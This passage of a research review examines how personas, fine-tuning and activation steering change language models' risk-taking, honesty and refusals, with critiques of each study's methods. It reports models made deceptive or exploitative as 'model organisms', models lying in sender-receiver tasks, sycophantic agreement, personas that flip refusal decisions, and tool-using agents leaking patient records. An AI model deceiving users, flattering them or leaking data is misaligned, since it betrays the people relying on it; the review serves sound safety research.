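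These rank correlations don't give the size of the effect. The earlier version estimated that each level of openness raised GPT-4o's *a* by 0.039, or about 0.31 from the lowest level to the highest. A rise from 0.6 to 0.9, for instance, would lift the certainty equivalent of a 50% chance of $100 from about $31 to $46. That is a large change, but $46 is still below the gamble's expected value of $50, and GPT-4o was not risk-seeking with gains at any level of openness. Claude 3 Sonnet, by contrast, went from cautious at low openness to risk-seeking at high openness.

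None of the other four traits had a detectable effect on GPT-4o's *a* or *b*. Agreeableness seemed to lower *L*, with a correlation of −.44, but the results for loss aversion are not very reliable. Neuroticism's correlation with *L* was .37 in the earlier version of the paper and −.04 in the published one. Both versions also describe the correlations as coming from gambles with only gains or only losses. *L* cancels out of the formula for such gambles, so either the description is wrong or the figures for *L* mean very little.

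The results for extraversion are evidence against simple word-matching. Its adjectives, which range from "timid" to "bold" and "adventurous and daring", are much more closely related to gambling than any in the list for openness, yet its correlation with *a* was only .21.

The adjective list for openness has a different problem, because it runs from "unintelligent" and "unanalytical" to "intelligent" and "analytical". A model playing an extremely unanalytical character may deliberately miscalculate, while one playing an analytical character goes back to choosing by average payoff. This would explain why GPT-4o approached risk neutrality as openness rose, but not why Claude 3 Sonnet went past it. Repeating the experiment without those two pairs of adjectives would be an easy way to test this explanation.

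*More Than Just Style* (2026) provides some evidence that a persona can change how much a model relies on calculation. It compared "thinking" and "feeling" personas, based on two opposing preferences in Jungian personality types, in four models. In every model, the thinking persona changed its choices more often than the feeling persona when the prompt for the same gambles also stated their average payoffs. In Llama 3.1 8B, the thinking persona changed 82.5% of its choices, compared with 50.0% for the feeling persona.

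The same comparison shows why "risk-taking" may be too broad a term. In three of the four models, the thinking version more often chose gambles whose payoffs varied less. But when choosing between machines, the thinking version of all four models was more likely to pick one with fewer past results, the less certain option. A persona can therefore make a model more cautious about known odds and less cautious about unknown ones.

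### Personas phrased as intentions

Kocielnik and colleagues found that specific intentions predicted models' behaviour better than broad traits did. In *Do LLM Agents Compromise Like Humans?*, Okada, Garg and colleagues (2026) applied this finding to persona design. They wrote eight short texts, most of which combined an attitude to risk with an intention for risky choices, and gave each text to 50 agents running on Llama 3.3 70B.

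The 400 agents played a foraging game for 120 rounds. In each round, an agent chose one of nine locations on a line leading towards a predator. Agents earned 1 point at location 1, 4 at location 2, and up to 81 at location 9. They lost 10 points if the predator attacked. Attacks were more likely closer to the predator, but the agents had to learn the odds from experience. None of the personas mentioned foraging, locations or predators.

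Okada and colleagues summarised each agent's choices with a single exponent applied to both gains and losses. A value below 1 means caution, 1 means risk neutrality and a value above 1 means risk-seeking. In the same game, people averaged 0.74 and Llama without a persona averaged 0.65.

| Attitude and intention in the persona | Average exponent |
|---|---|
| Avoiding risk is wise; take the sure option | 0.00 |
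| Risk-taking is generally unwise; lean towards safety | 0.00 |
| The highest average payoff is best; weigh gain and loss evenly | 0.33 |
| A fair risk can be worth taking; be bold only when it pays on balance | 0.57 |
| Risk and safety matter about equally; no strong intention | 0.70 |
| Risk-taking is generally worthwhile; lean towards boldness | 1.40 |
| Moderate risks are generally worthwhile; lean towards boldness | 1.43 |
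| Risks for a larger reward are worthwhile; take the bold option | 1.46 |

On the main five-step scale, from the most cautious text to the boldest, the rank correlation between persona and exponent was .94. But the choices changed abruptly along the scale. Agents with either of the two most cautious personas stayed at location 1 in every round, including those told only to "lean toward the safer option". Their exponent of zero is just the lowest value the fitting procedure allowed. Agents with the three boldest personas behaved almost identically.

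The persona that favoured the highest average payoff should have produced an exponent of 1, which indicates risk neutrality. It produced 0.33, and Okada and colleagues used it as their "risk-averse" persona in a later experiment with pairs of agents. Before pairing, agents with this persona earned the least of the three groups, at 7.7 points per round, compared with 11.6 for agents without a persona and 14.7 for those with a bold one. One likely reason for the low earnings is that the agents had to answer with a single digit and had no room to work out which location paid best.

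A smaller pilot compared three ways of writing a persona, with five levels of each and ten agents per level. The average exponent ranged from 0 to 1.34 with intentions and from 0 to 1.35 with plain labels such as "a moderately risk-tolerant person". Statements based on the Big Five produced a narrower range, from 0.07 to 0.92, and like GPT-4o's openness settings, they never made the model risk-seeking.

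The pilot gives little reason to prefer intentions to labels. Both name risk directly, so a model that was following instructions would be expected to respond strongly to them. Okada and colleagues' figures show that all three methods changed how the agents learned from attacks, though they raise this as a further objection to the Big Five statements. The size of the broad traits' effect on the exponent is more interesting. The effect was clear, even though a persona high in self-regulation did not reliably change how many cards models turned over in an earlier experiment with the Columbia Card Task.

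### Steering compared with prompting

Fan and colleagues recorded the smallest prize for which Llama 3.3 70B gave up a guaranteed 50 tokens for a 50% chance of winning. Without probability weighting, prospect theory predicts a switch at 50 × 2^(1/*a*) tokens, so each switching point corresponds to a value of *a*. The conversions in the last column use this formula.

| Condition | Switching point (tokens) | Implied *a* |
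|---|---|---|
| No persona | About 125 | 0.76 |
| "Slightly risky" persona | 20–25 | None |
| Step-by-step reasoning | About 140 | 0.67 |
| Six worked examples with reasoning | 97–101 | 1.05–0.99 |
| Two risk features raised | 65–75 | 2.6–1.7 |

No value of *a* can explain the "slightly risky" persona's choices, because at those prizes even a winning gamble pays less than the certain 50 tokens. Raising the two features gave the model a very strong preference for risk, but that preference still depended on the size of the prize and changed gradually with how much the features were raised.

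Better prompts did not produce the same gradual control. Fan and colleagues varied the share of risky choices in the six worked examples from none to all, but the switching point stayed close to 100. The model apparently learned from the examples to compare average payoffs rather than imitate the choices. Asking for step-by-step reasoning made the model more cautious.

The advantage of steering over prompting depended on the game. In the ultimatum game, the model is offered a share of 100 tokens, and both players get nothing if it refuses. Without a persona, the model began to accept at about 30 tokens. An altruistic persona lowered this threshold to 10, and steering along a linear probe's direction moved it between 30 and 60. But worked examples also shifted the threshold gradually, so a good prompt was about as useful as steering.

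Fan and colleagues treat accepting a low offer as a sign of altruism. A completely selfish player would accept it too, since 10 tokens are better than none. The experiment therefore shows that the model's acceptance of offers can be controlled, but it can't show whether the model became kinder or just less willing to punish an unfair offer.

Steering vectors also differ in how closely they relate to the behaviour. *Steering Risk Preferences in Large Language Models* (2025) made two vectors from Gemma 2 9B's own responses to risky choices and a third from the difference between risk-related and safety-related words. Like the probe direction, all three are based on risk itself, so they can't be used to test whether a broader personality affects gambling. *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking* (2026) has a vector better suited to that test. It comes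 from personas that are high in openness and extraversion and low in the other three traits. Their descriptions contain no risk vocabulary, but phrases such as "comfortable with ambiguity and change" come fairly close to describing someone who takes risks.

### Rich and poor gamblers

Some experiments give a model circumstances instead of a trait. Dubedy (2026), in *Persona-Conditioned Risk Behavior in Large Language Models*, had GPT-4.1 play three slot machines as a rich, middle-income or poor character. A winning bet paid back double the stake. Bets won 50% of the time on one machine and 35% on another, while on the third the chance of winning started at 40% and rose after each loss. Each character played 50 sessions of up to 50 rounds on each machine.

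| Character | Starting money | Goal in the prompt | Average rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rich | $10,000 | "Preserve wealth and avoid unnecessary risk." | 1.1 |
| Middle | $500 | "Achieve steady growth while managing risk." | 7.8 |
| Poor | $50 | "Take calculated risks to improve your financial situation." | 37.4 |

Every session by the middle and poor characters lasted longer than the rich character's longest session. The round in which a character stops also counts, so the rich character's average of 1.1 rounds means it usually left without betting. The poor character's median session was 50 rounds, the maximum. It bet less per round than the middle character ($6.74 against $22.48), but a larger share of its starting money.

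Dubedy interprets the pattern through prospect theory. On this account, the poor character feels it is already in a position of loss, where people tend to seek risk, while the rich one has no reason to gamble.

Prospect theory predicts this only with an extra assumption. Its value function depends on gains and losses from a reference point, so if each character's reference point is its starting money, wealth makes no difference. On the fair machine, a player with an *L* of 2.25 would refuse every bet, whether rich or poor, because the possible loss outweighs an equal gain. To explain the poor character's bets, the theory must assume a reference point well above $50, such as the income the character would like to have. Dubedy didn't measure the reference point. A player with such a target should also behave differently as wins bring it closer, but the poor character's bets stayed stable after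 winning and losing streaks. Its ratings of the risk also hardly changed over a session (a correlation of .03 with the round number).

The goals in the prompts offer a simpler explanation. The rich character is told to avoid unnecessary risks, and a slot machine is an obvious one, so walking away follows its instructions. The poor character is told to take "calculated" risks but not when to stop. The word "calculated" should perhaps have ruled out the 35% machine, which loses 30 cents per dollar on average, but GPT-4.1 rated that machine almost as fair as the fair one (54 versus 60 out of 100).

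Dubedy replies that the prompt doesn't specify how long to play or which strategy to report. That is true, but the prompt does set the direction of the difference between the characters, and the 50-round limit accounts for much of the size of that difference. Dubedy also acknowledges that the model may just be completing stereotypes of rich and poor people. Swapping the goals would separate the effect of wealth from that of the instruction. The character with $10,000 would then look for calculated risks, and the one with $50 would protect its money.

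### Stocks and bonds

Liu, Yang and Tam (2025), in *Evaluating and Aligning Human Economic Risk Preferences in LLMs*, tested personas without a goal. Each of the 400 personas had a name, age, job and interests, and they were split evenly by gender and by decade of age from 20 to 60. Llama 3 8B and OLMo 2 7B took on each persona and divided $10 between a fund that tracks the American stock market and safer government bonds. The prompt gave the past returns of both and how much those returns had varied.

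Llama put an average of $6.33 into stocks when role-playing men and $5.11 when role-playing women. Characters in their twenties invested $6.51, and those in their fifties $4.31. OLMo showed smaller differences in the same direction, investing $7.13 as men and $6.50 as women. Both models invested less when the prompt gave returns from recessions. The gender and age differences match research on people, in which women and older people are more cautious on average.

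The models' descriptions of the same characters were far more extreme. When Liu and colleagues asked for each character's attitude to risk, Llama classified 94.5% of the women as risk-averse but only 24.5% of the men. This stereotype produced a difference of only $1.22 between the sexes in the investment task, and no difference when the characters chose between gambles and certain sums, where Llama's *a* was 1.22 for both. The difference may have disappeared because the gamble prompt stated the average payoff, which gave the model an answer that didn't depend on the character.

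Liu and colleagues then trained the models to prefer statements about risk that suited each character, such as "It feels thrilling to place risky bets or gambles" for a risk-seeker. They used the models' own classifications of each character's attitude, so the training data also contained the stereotypes. They tested the trained models on new characters whose descriptions made their attitudes to gains and losses clear.

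Training moved *L* in the intended direction. For characters who sought risk with both gains and losses, Llama's *L* fell from 0.42 to 0.16, and for those who avoided both it rose from 0.32 to 0.55. The improvement in *b* is doubtful, because Liu and colleagues count a higher *b* as more risk-seeking with losses, while the formula implies the reverse. With *b* = 2, a person would pay up to $71 to avoid a 50% chance of losing $100, although the average loss is only $50. Training left *a* almost unchanged. Even the most cautious characters kept an *a* of about 1.21, which is risk-seeking with gains, and an *L* about a quarter of the human median.

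## Dark Triad traits and exploitation, deception and harm

The Dark Triad traits of Machiavellianism, narcissism and psychopathy concern what a person is willing to do to others. They interest safety researchers because they are associated with lying and manipulation, which developers try to train out of their models. Researchers who induce one of these traits in a model create a "model organism", a model made to misbehave so that they can study the misbehaviour under controlled conditions.

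In an early experiment, Hagendorff (2023), in *Deception Abilities Emerged in Large Language Models*, tested whether a prompt meant to induce Machiavellianism made models more deceptive. The first task described a house with a cheap object in one room and an expensive object in another. Somebody who wanted to see the expensive object asked the model where it was. GPT-4 recommended the wrong room 0.42% of the time without the prompt and 59.58% of the time with it. In the second task, the model had to label one of two boxes, and GPT-4's misleading labels rose from 22.92% to 90.83% with the prompt. ChatGPT's deceptive choices rose from 9% to 53% in the first task and from 36% to 49% in the second.

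The prompt never mentioned lying, but it told the model that it had rivals and asked how it would get ahead, even by unethical means. The model had to write roughly 100 words on this before it chose a room or a box. By then its context contained a plan for taking advantage of people, so the experiment can't separate the effect of a Machiavellian disposition from the effect of that plan.

### Training on questionnaire answers

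Lulla and colleagues used fine-tuning instead. They first gave questionnaires and tasks to 318 people, 277 of whom had complete data, to find out which measures distinguish the three traits. Willingness to cause harm in moral dilemmas helped predict Machiavellianism, and lying helped predict narcissism. The researchers left risk-taking games out of the model experiments because these were less useful and depend on feedback after each move.

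Lulla and colleagues fine-tuned models on statements from personality questionnaires, each paired with the most extreme answer in the direction of the trait, either strong agreement or strong disagreement. There were 36 examples for Machiavellianism, 40 for narcissism and 64 for psychopathy, or about 140 in the combined "dark" set. OpenAI's usage policies ruled out 20 of the psychopathy statements for its models. Half the answers agreed and half disagreed, so a model couldn't reproduce them by agreeing with everything. Reversing the answers in these four sets gave four "light" sets. The researchers trained seven base models (four versions of GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, two Gemini models and Llama 3.3 70B) on each of the eight sets, which made 56 fine-tuned models.

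The trained models then answered a different Dark Triad questionnaire, which had no items in common with the training data. Machiavellian training raised the average Machiavellianism score from 2.73 to 4.22 on a five-point scale, so the models had learned more than the specific answers they were trained on. However, psychopathy scores rose most whichever trait the training targeted, so the models had not learned three distinct traits. Narcissism training, for example, raised psychopathy by 1.20 points and narcissism by 1.04.

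Lulla and colleagues argue that the traits spread to new situations without any instruction to deceive or harm. But they used a system prompt that described the model as a simulator of personality profiles and told it to reflect the relevant traits in its behaviour. If that prompt was present during the tests, it instructed the models to carry the traits over to new tasks, though it did not specifically tell them to deceive or harm.

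### Harm in moral dilemmas

The dilemmas follow a design by the psychologists Paul Conway and Bertram Gawronski, who wrote them in pairs. In an incongruent dilemma, a harmful act would prevent something worse, so a rule against harm conflicts with a concern for the best outcome. In the congruent version, the same act brings too little benefit to justify the harm, so it is wrong by both standards. One pair is about painful animal testing, which is done to find a cure for AIDS in the incongruent version and to develop cosmetics in the congruent one. The table gives the share of dilemmas in which the models endorsed the harmful act.

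| Training | Congruent dilemmas | Incongruent dilemmas |
|---|---|---|
| None | 22.3% | 49.6% |
| Combined dark set | 44.3% | 71.9% |
| Machiavellianism | 54.0% | 71.2% |
| Psychopathy | 50.2% | 70.6% |
| Narcissism | 40.3% | 67.5% |

Conway and Gawronski's method uses both kinds of dilemma to separate a concern for outcomes from an aversion to causing harm:

concern for outcomes = congruent rejection rate − incongruent rejection rate

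aversion to harm = incongruent rejection rate / (1 − concern for outcomes)

The untrained models rejected harm in 77.7% of congruent dilemmas and 50.4% of incongruent ones. Their concern for outcomes was therefore 0.27, and their aversion to harm was 0.504 / 0.727 ≈ 0.69. The same calculation gives 0.28 and 0.39 for the combined dark models, so the training left concern for outcomes almost unchanged and cut aversion to harm by more than 40%. The Machiavellian models' concern for outcomes fell to 0.17, which is odd for a trait that psychologists associate with calculated behavior. This looks more like callousness than strategy, because these models had become more willing to cause harm for little benefit.

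### Lies to an uninformed partner

In the sender-receiver task, only the sender knows what two options pay. Suppose option A pays the sender $4 and the receiver $6, while option B pays the sender $6 and the receiver $4. The sender recommends one option and can profit by lying that B pays the receiver more. Lulla and colleagues used three scenarios in which lying earned the sender more and three in which the truth helped the receiver at little or no cost to the sender.

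Before training, the models told an average of 1.03 lies in the first three scenarios. The combined dark models told 1.44 and the narcissistic models 1.62, the highest figure. The average number of honest messages in the other three scenarios fell from 2.41 to 2.31 in the combined dark models and to 1.81 in the narcissistic models.

A model that chose between the two messages at random would average 1.5 lies and 1.5 honest messages. All four groups of dark models averaged between 1.43 and 1.62 lies, and their honesty scores also moved towards 1.5. Lulla and colleagues acknowledge that the training made the models worse at following instructions, because the models overfitted to very short answers. Some of the extra lying may therefore be due to confusion. Confusion could also explain part of the rise in the congruent dilemmas, where endorsement moved from 22% towards 50%, but not the rise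 in the incongruent ones, where endorsement rose from 50% to about 70%.

The narcissistic models told the most lies, and Lulla and colleagues treat this as a match with their human results. But the human evidence for a link between narcissism and lying is weak. All their other measures together predicted narcissism in people left out of the fit slightly worse than giving everyone the average score (a cross-validated *R*² of −.09).

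### Two ways of choosing features

In *Exploitation Without Deception*, Berg and Lulla (2026) steered Llama 3.3 70B with features from a sparse autoencoder, without changing the model's weights. They compared two ways of choosing the features.

In the contrastive method, the model responded to 140 questionnaire items in two or three sentences each, once under a dark persona and once under a kind one. Berg and Lulla selected the three features that best distinguished the dark responses from the kind ones, labeled "Manipulation and control", "Disregard for societal expectations" and "Acting without consequences". Answers that only stated agreement or disagreement gave no useful contrast, although they had been enough for fine-tuning. When Berg and Lulla repeated the search with 15 handwritten scenarios, the manipulation feature again came first, but only two of the top five features were the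 same as before.

The keyword method searched the feature labels for words such as "narcissistic" and "Machiavellian". It produced three different features, with labels about threats, narcissism and Machiavellian ideas.

Berg and Lulla then gave the steered model a Dark Triad questionnaire, the moral dilemmas and 12 short vignettes about situations such as a colleague's mistake or a public insult. The model rated its response to each vignette from 1 to 5, with higher scores for darker conduct. In a further condition, they used a Machiavellian persona prompt instead of steering.

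| Condition | Questionnaire | Vignettes | Harm endorsed, congruent | Harm endorsed, incongruent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 2.56 | 1.38 | 20% | 20% |
| Contrastive features, +0.2 | 2.72 | 1.60 | 18% | 40% |
| Contrastive features, +0.4 | 3.31 | 2.15 | 48% | 50% |
| Contrastive features, −0.4 | 2.51 | 1.33 | 40% | 36% |
| Keyword features, +0.4 | 2.96 | 1.33 | 46% | 56% |
| Persona prompt | 4.66 | 4.83 | 40% | 50% |

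The contrastive features changed both the model's description of itself and its answers to the vignettes, while the keyword features changed only its self-description. Weaker steering by the keyword features can't fully explain this difference, because at +0.2 the contrastive features moved the questionnaire score less than the keyword features did (0.16 against 0.40) and still raised the vignette score. A feature labelled "narcissistic" may respond to text about narcissism without having much influence on selfish choices. However, the comparison favoured the contrastive features because Berg and Lulla had already used the same vignettes to choose how many features to raise and by how much.

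Self-reports of dark traits can change even when nobody tries to induce them. Chang and colleagues found that games with a malicious opponent made Llama 3.3 70B describe itself as less agreeable, and that its Machiavellianism score rose by 0.36 out of 1 in the same games.

The results on moral dilemmas complicate the conclusion that only the contrastive features affect behaviour. The keyword features raised harm endorsement about as much as the contrastive ones did. Turning the contrastive features down, which should have made the model kinder, also raised it. Part of the increase may therefore come from disturbing the model's activations in any direction. The scoring is another problem. A rating of 4 or 5 counted as endorsement, and nearly all the endorsed dilemmas under strong steering scored exactly 4, so a one-point shift could turn a refusal into an endorsement.

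Each feature also had a somewhat different effect when Berg and Lulla raised it alone. The manipulation feature mainly affected exploitation, while the "without consequences" feature also increased aggression and callousness. On the vignettes, the separate increases were 0.19, 0.34 and 0.32, which add up to 0.85, while the combined increase was 0.77. These figures don't support Berg and Lulla's conclusion that the features strengthen one another, which rests on their claim that the combined effect was larger than the sum of the separate effects.

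### What the behavioural scores measure

Berg and Lulla report a Cohen's *d* of 10.62 for the effect of the contrastive features on vignette scores, but the average score rose by only 0.77 points, about a fifth of the scale, to 2.15, well below the midpoint of 3. The *d* is so high because the model gave almost the same answers in each of its five runs, with standard deviations of 0.05 and 0.09. The persona prompt had a *d* of 106.89 because its runs were similarly uniform.

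The average rise of 0.77 across 12 vignettes amounts to about 9 points in total, and four vignettes contributed 7 of them. Scores rose from 2 to 4 for reporting a colleague's error for personal advantage and for claiming credit for a team's work, from 2.0 to 3.6 for letting a profitable misunderstanding continue, and from 2.0 to 3.4 for retaliating for an insult. These are sizeable changes in the intended direction, but they come from four situations in one model.

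The model had nothing to win or lose in any of the vignettes. It read about a situation and answered with a digit, under a system prompt that called the exercise a personality questionnaire. The vignettes are more specific than "I like to manipulate people", but the answers are still statements about what the model would do. The dilemmas in both studies have the same limitation. The sender-receiver task comes closest to an action because the message itself is the lie, but there was no actual receiver.

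The two studies also appear to score one empathy measure, affective dissonance, in opposite directions. Affective dissonance is an inappropriate emotional response to other people's suffering, such as enjoying it. In Lulla and colleagues' results, the fine-tuned Machiavellian models' score fell from 4.64 to 2.39. In Berg and Lulla's, strong steering raised the score from 1.25 to 2.33. Lulla and colleagues seem to use high scores for the absence of dissonance, which would also explain why people with darker traits scored lower. Subtracting a score from 6 reverses a five-point scale, so 4.64 becomes 1.36 and 2.39 becomes 3.61. Both interventions therefore increased the models' reported enjoyment of suffering, and fine-tuning increased it more.

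Steering produced a pattern that psychologists associate with people high in Dark Triad traits, who often understand feelings they don't share. The model's callousness score rose from 1.77 to 3.73, while its score for recognising emotions fell only from 3.92 to 3.50. Both scores are self-reports, so they don't establish how well the steered model could recognise emotions.

### Why the deception results differ

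Fine-tuning seemed to make models lie more, while steering left lying unchanged.

| | Lulla and colleagues | Berg and Lulla |
|---|---|---|
| Method | Fine-tuning on questionnaire answers | Raising three contrastive features |
| Models | Seven, with results averaged | Llama 3.3 70B |
| Tests | Three scenarios in which lying pays | The same kind of task, plus two vignettes |
| Result | Lies rose from 1.03 to 1.44 out of three | Same answers in the task; both vignettes stayed at 1.00 |

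Berg and Lulla suggest that safety training protects models against deception more firmly than against exploitation. This could explain why the two studies' results differ, since fine-tuning changes the weights that provide this protection, while steering leaves them unchanged. The training data may also have contributed. Several of the questionnaire statements concern honesty and lying, so the models were fine-tuned to express a favourable attitude to deceit, whereas none of the three features used for steering has a label about lying. Both studies tested Llama 3.3 70B, but Lulla and colleagues averaged its results with those of six other models, so it may not have lied more even after fine-tuning.

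A simpler explanation is that Berg and Lulla's version of the task didn't measure deception. Llama gave the same answers in every condition, including under the Machiavellian prompt that pushed its vignette score almost to the maximum. When the researchers swapped the payoffs of the two options, the model still recommended option B. They interpret this as a preference for option B and point out that the model was at least reading the messages, because its numerical answer changed when they reordered them. But a recommendation that stays the same when the payoffs are swapped doesn't depend on who gains, so it isn't evidence of whether the model is honest.

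The two deception vignettes are better evidence. Steering left both at the lowest possible score, one about letting a colleague take the blame and the other about hiding a defect from a car buyer. The persona prompt did raise both scores. Its average of 4.83 across all 12 vignettes puts its total only 2 points below the maximum, so each of these two must have scored at least 3.

Even so, the line between exploitation and deception depends on how Berg and Lulla sorted the items. They counted letting a profitable misunderstanding continue as exploitation, though it deceives someone by silence, and steering raised that item's score by 1.6 points. In one of the moral dilemmas, steering also made the model endorse hiding a sexually transmitted disease from a partner. The steered model was more willing to conceal the truth in some situations but not others, and there are too few examples to say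 that exploitation and deception depend on separate mechanisms.

### Dark personas inside a task

A stronger test would give an agent a dark trait and a job to do, with a profitable way to break the rules. *Persona Dynamics* comes close in some respects. Lim, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Dynamics*, guided agents through 25 text adventure games in which one action affects what happens next. The agents learned by trial and error to estimate how many points each action would bring. A classifier then judged whether the action matched a trait, with −1 for a low level of the trait, 0 for neutral and 1 for a high level:

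adjusted value = estimated value + γ × match

A positive γ pushes the agent towards actions that fit the trait, and a negative γ pushes it away from them.

Some games require violence, such as *Zork 1*, where the player has to kill a troll to get past it. Where the winning route required antisocial actions, the high-psychopathy agent gave those actions a probability of 25.5%, compared with 20.7% for the high-Machiavellianism agent, 9.8% for the highly agreeable agent and 1.4% for the low-psychopathy agent. Across all its actions, though, the high-psychopathy agent was the only one of the 16 whose behaviour didn't move in the intended direction.

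The method nearly guarantees the higher probability, because its formula rewards actions that the classifier labels psychopathic. The game's rules also allow killing the troll. Human players' choices matched the high-psychopathy agent's more often than any other agent's, probably because of what the games require rather than the players' personalities.

In *The Shadow Self*, Chen, Su and colleagues (2026) tested 21 agents with tools in more realistic scenarios, where nobody asked for anything harmful and all the tools worked. In one example, an assistant that summarises patient records for a busy hospital can save time by sending them to an outside service, but this would leak private data. Another language model judged whether the agents' reasoning and actions were risky. Risky actions were common across the agents, and their frequency depended strongly on the persona in the prompt. However,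 these personas did not represent the Dark Triad, so the experiment can't show whether a model that endorses exploitation in a questionnaire would also leak the records.

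## Ordinary traits, honesty and rule-following

Many companies might want a relaxed or agreeable assistant, though few would deploy a psychopathic one. If ordinary traits such as agreeableness also change how truthfully a model answers or which requests it refuses, then a company's choice of tone affects safety.

### Safety and knowledge tests

In *Psychometric Personality Shaping Modulates Capabilities and Safety in Language Models*, Fitz, Romero and colleagues (2025) tested GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-V3 and three Llama models. They set each Big Five trait to low, medium or high with the adjective lists from Serapio-García and colleagues. The low-conscientiousness prompt, for example, told the model to respond in a way that matched a description including "extremely unsure", "extremely irresponsible" and "extremely careless". The models then took these tests:

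- MMLU tests general knowledge and reasoning.
- TruthfulQA asks questions that many people answer with a common false belief.
- ETHICS has five parts: everyday morality, duties, justice, well-being and virtue.
- A sycophancy test disputes the model's answer to a factual question and records how often the model changes it.
- WMDP tests knowledge that could help someone build weapons or attack computers, so a lower score counts as safer.

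Each cell in the table gives three percentages: without a persona, with low conscientiousness and with low agreeableness.

| Model | MMLU | TruthfulQA | Everyday morality | Answer changed when disputed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 84.6 / 67.8 / 83.8 | 83.2 / 44.4 / 80.5 | 71.4 / 38.7 / 41.3 | 9.5 / 98.8 / 1.6 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 89.4 / 88.3 / 87.6 | 78.1 / 72.9 / 75.0 | 71.5 / 67.0 / 39.5 | 40.5 / 80.7 / 13.2 |
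| Llama 4 Maverick | 89.0 / 86.3 / 87.6 | 77.2 / 65.0 / 74.5 | 64.9 / 60.1 / 44.7 | 62.5 / 65.8 / 23.9 |
| Llama 3 70B | 77.8 / 69.8 / 73.4 | 71.5 / 43.3 / 57.2 | 67.0 / 45.2 / 38.4 | 79.2 / 87.1 / 6.4 |
| Llama 3 8B | 63.5 / 58.9 / 52.6 | 49.6 / 50.6 / 47.7 | 63.0 / 51.3 / 43.0 | 91.7 / 83.8 / 58.1 |

Low conscientiousness lowered GPT-4.1's scores on both general knowledge and safety tests. It hardly affected DeepSeek-V3's general knowledge but doubled how often the model gave in to the user. Fitz and colleagues write that low conscientiousness lowered models' scores on safety tasks by 20 to 40 points, but Llama 4 Maverick's largest loss on the truthfulness and ethics tests was 12.2 points. GPT-4.1's score on the hazardous biology questions in WMDP also fell, from 86.0 to 70.4. A lower WMDP score is treated as safer, but this drop probably reflects the same loss of ability as the model's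 lower score on MMLU, the general knowledge test.

Carelessness alone doesn't explain GPT-4.1's results. Guessing on 28% of all questions would account for the drop in its MMLU score to about 68, but it would have lowered the model's score on duties only from 76.6 to about 69. That score actually fell to 46.4, slightly below the 50% expected from guessing on every question.

Low agreeableness had a narrower effect. It left MMLU scores almost unchanged in the three strongest models but pushed everyday morality scores below 50% in all five. The morality questions ask whether an action is clearly wrong, so a model that scores well below 50% probably recognises many of the right answers and gives the opposite ones. The prompt called the character "immoral" and "dishonest", and an immoral character would presumably approve of immoral acts. High agreeableness barely changed GPT-4.1's scores on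 the morality questions (72.4) or on TruthfulQA (83.8).

Extraversion is a better test of whether a harmless trait affects truthfulness, because none of its adjectives are about honesty. High extraversion lowered TruthfulQA scores in all five models, by 3 to 9 points. Fitz and colleagues link this to research in which extraverts were more willing to deceive. But TruthfulQA measures resistance to popular misconceptions, and a model playing a talkative, bold character may repeat them without trying to deceive. A prompt that set all five traits to medium raised scores in every model, by 2 to 12 points, so higher scores didn't require a more virtuous character.

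The results also depended on which traits appeared together. When Fitz and colleagues combined low conscientiousness with low agreeableness and high extraversion, GPT-4.1's self-rated conscientiousness was 1.17 out of 5, almost the same as the 1.10 under low conscientiousness alone. Yet it scored 83.7 instead of 67.8 on MMLU and 74.2 instead of 44.4 on TruthfulQA. A general lack of conscientiousness should have lowered scores by similar amounts in both cases. Changing the tone of the prompt or the order of its adjectives mattered less. Across these variations, scores were still higher under high conscientiousness than under low, by 13 points on TruthfulQA and 14 on everyday morality, compared with 4 on MMLU.

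### Agreeable characters and agreement

*Too Nice to Tell the Truth* (Shah, Mishra and Silpasuwanchai, 2026) tested whether agreeable characters are more likely to tell users what they want to hear. The study gave 13 small open models 275 characters, from confrontational critics to accommodating mediators. Each character responded to 4,950 prompts in which a user stated an opinion and asked for agreement. In nine models, more agreeable characters agreed with users more often, with correlations of up to .87. In gpt-oss-20b, they agreed less often, with a correlation of −.48.

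However, most models agreed less when playing a character than they did by default. Llama 3.1 8B, which had the .87 correlation, agreed 36% of the time by default and only 5% on average in character. An agreeable persona may therefore be more sycophantic than a blunt one but less so than the ordinary assistant. The results are also weak evidence about truthfulness, since the prompts covered ethics, politics and personal choices. A program classified the replies partly by keywords, so it may have missed agreement that a character expressed in an unusual way.

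### Characters and refusals

Refusing a harmful request is closer to a decision than answering a test question about morality. Cao (2026), in *Making Your LLMs More Objective*, gave three small open models 15 characters: five personality traits, five ordinary jobs and five roles designed to test the models' safeguards. The study measured the change in two ways:

deviation = average size of the change in refusal rate under each character

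flip rate = share of decisions that differ from the model's decision without a character

Suppose that, out of 100 requests, a character makes a model refuse 10 that it used to answer and answer 10 that it used to refuse. The refusal rate hasn't changed, so the deviation is zero, but the flip rate is 20%.

Cao then trained the models to make the same decisions with and without a character. To do this, Cao recorded how each character changed the model's activations on harmful requests and found the four directions that accounted for most of the differences. The training program then ran each request with and without a character and adjusted the model to bring the two sets of activations closer together along those four directions only. The training data included 1,000 harmless requests alongside 1,000 harmful ones, so that the model couldn't become consistent by refusing everything.

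| Measure, before → after training | Llama 3.2 3B | Qwen3.5 4B | Gemma 4 E2B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests refused | 71.4% → 77.8% | 93.9% → 97.4% | 77.0% → 91.8% |
| Flip rate on harmful requests | 12.4% → 5.7% | 9.1% → 4.0% | 18.1% → 4.7% |
| Harmless requests refused | 14.0% → 15.5% | 22.0% → 23.0% | 25.4% → 24.1% |
| Flip rate on harmless requests | 11.4% → 4.5% | 21.0% → 7.5% | 20.3% → 7.7% |
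| Average score on ability tests | 52.8 → 52.7 | 69.5 → 70.0 | 69.9 → 69.9 |

The training made decisions much more stable with almost no loss of ability. It also worked on three characters that Cao had kept out of the training. For these, the flip rate on harmful requests fell from 12.5% to 6.5% in Llama, from 9.3% to 3.5% in Qwen and from 13.9% to 5.3% in Gemma. Refusals of harmful requests rose as a by-product, because the training target was the model's own earlier behaviour without a character.

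In a control experiment on Llama, Cao used four random directions instead of the chosen ones. This lowered the flip rate on harmful requests only to 8.5% and raised refusals of harmless requests to 22%, so the choice of directions mattered. The differences among 15 characters can span at most 14 directions, which makes it less impressive that four directions captured 77 to 79% of the variation.

These averages combine personality traits with jobs and adversarial roles, so they don't show how much an agreeable or conscientious character changes refusals, though Cao reports that the personality traits had an effect of their own. The measures cover refusals and ability, but not whether the trained models still played their characters convincingly.

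### Safety training from personality statements

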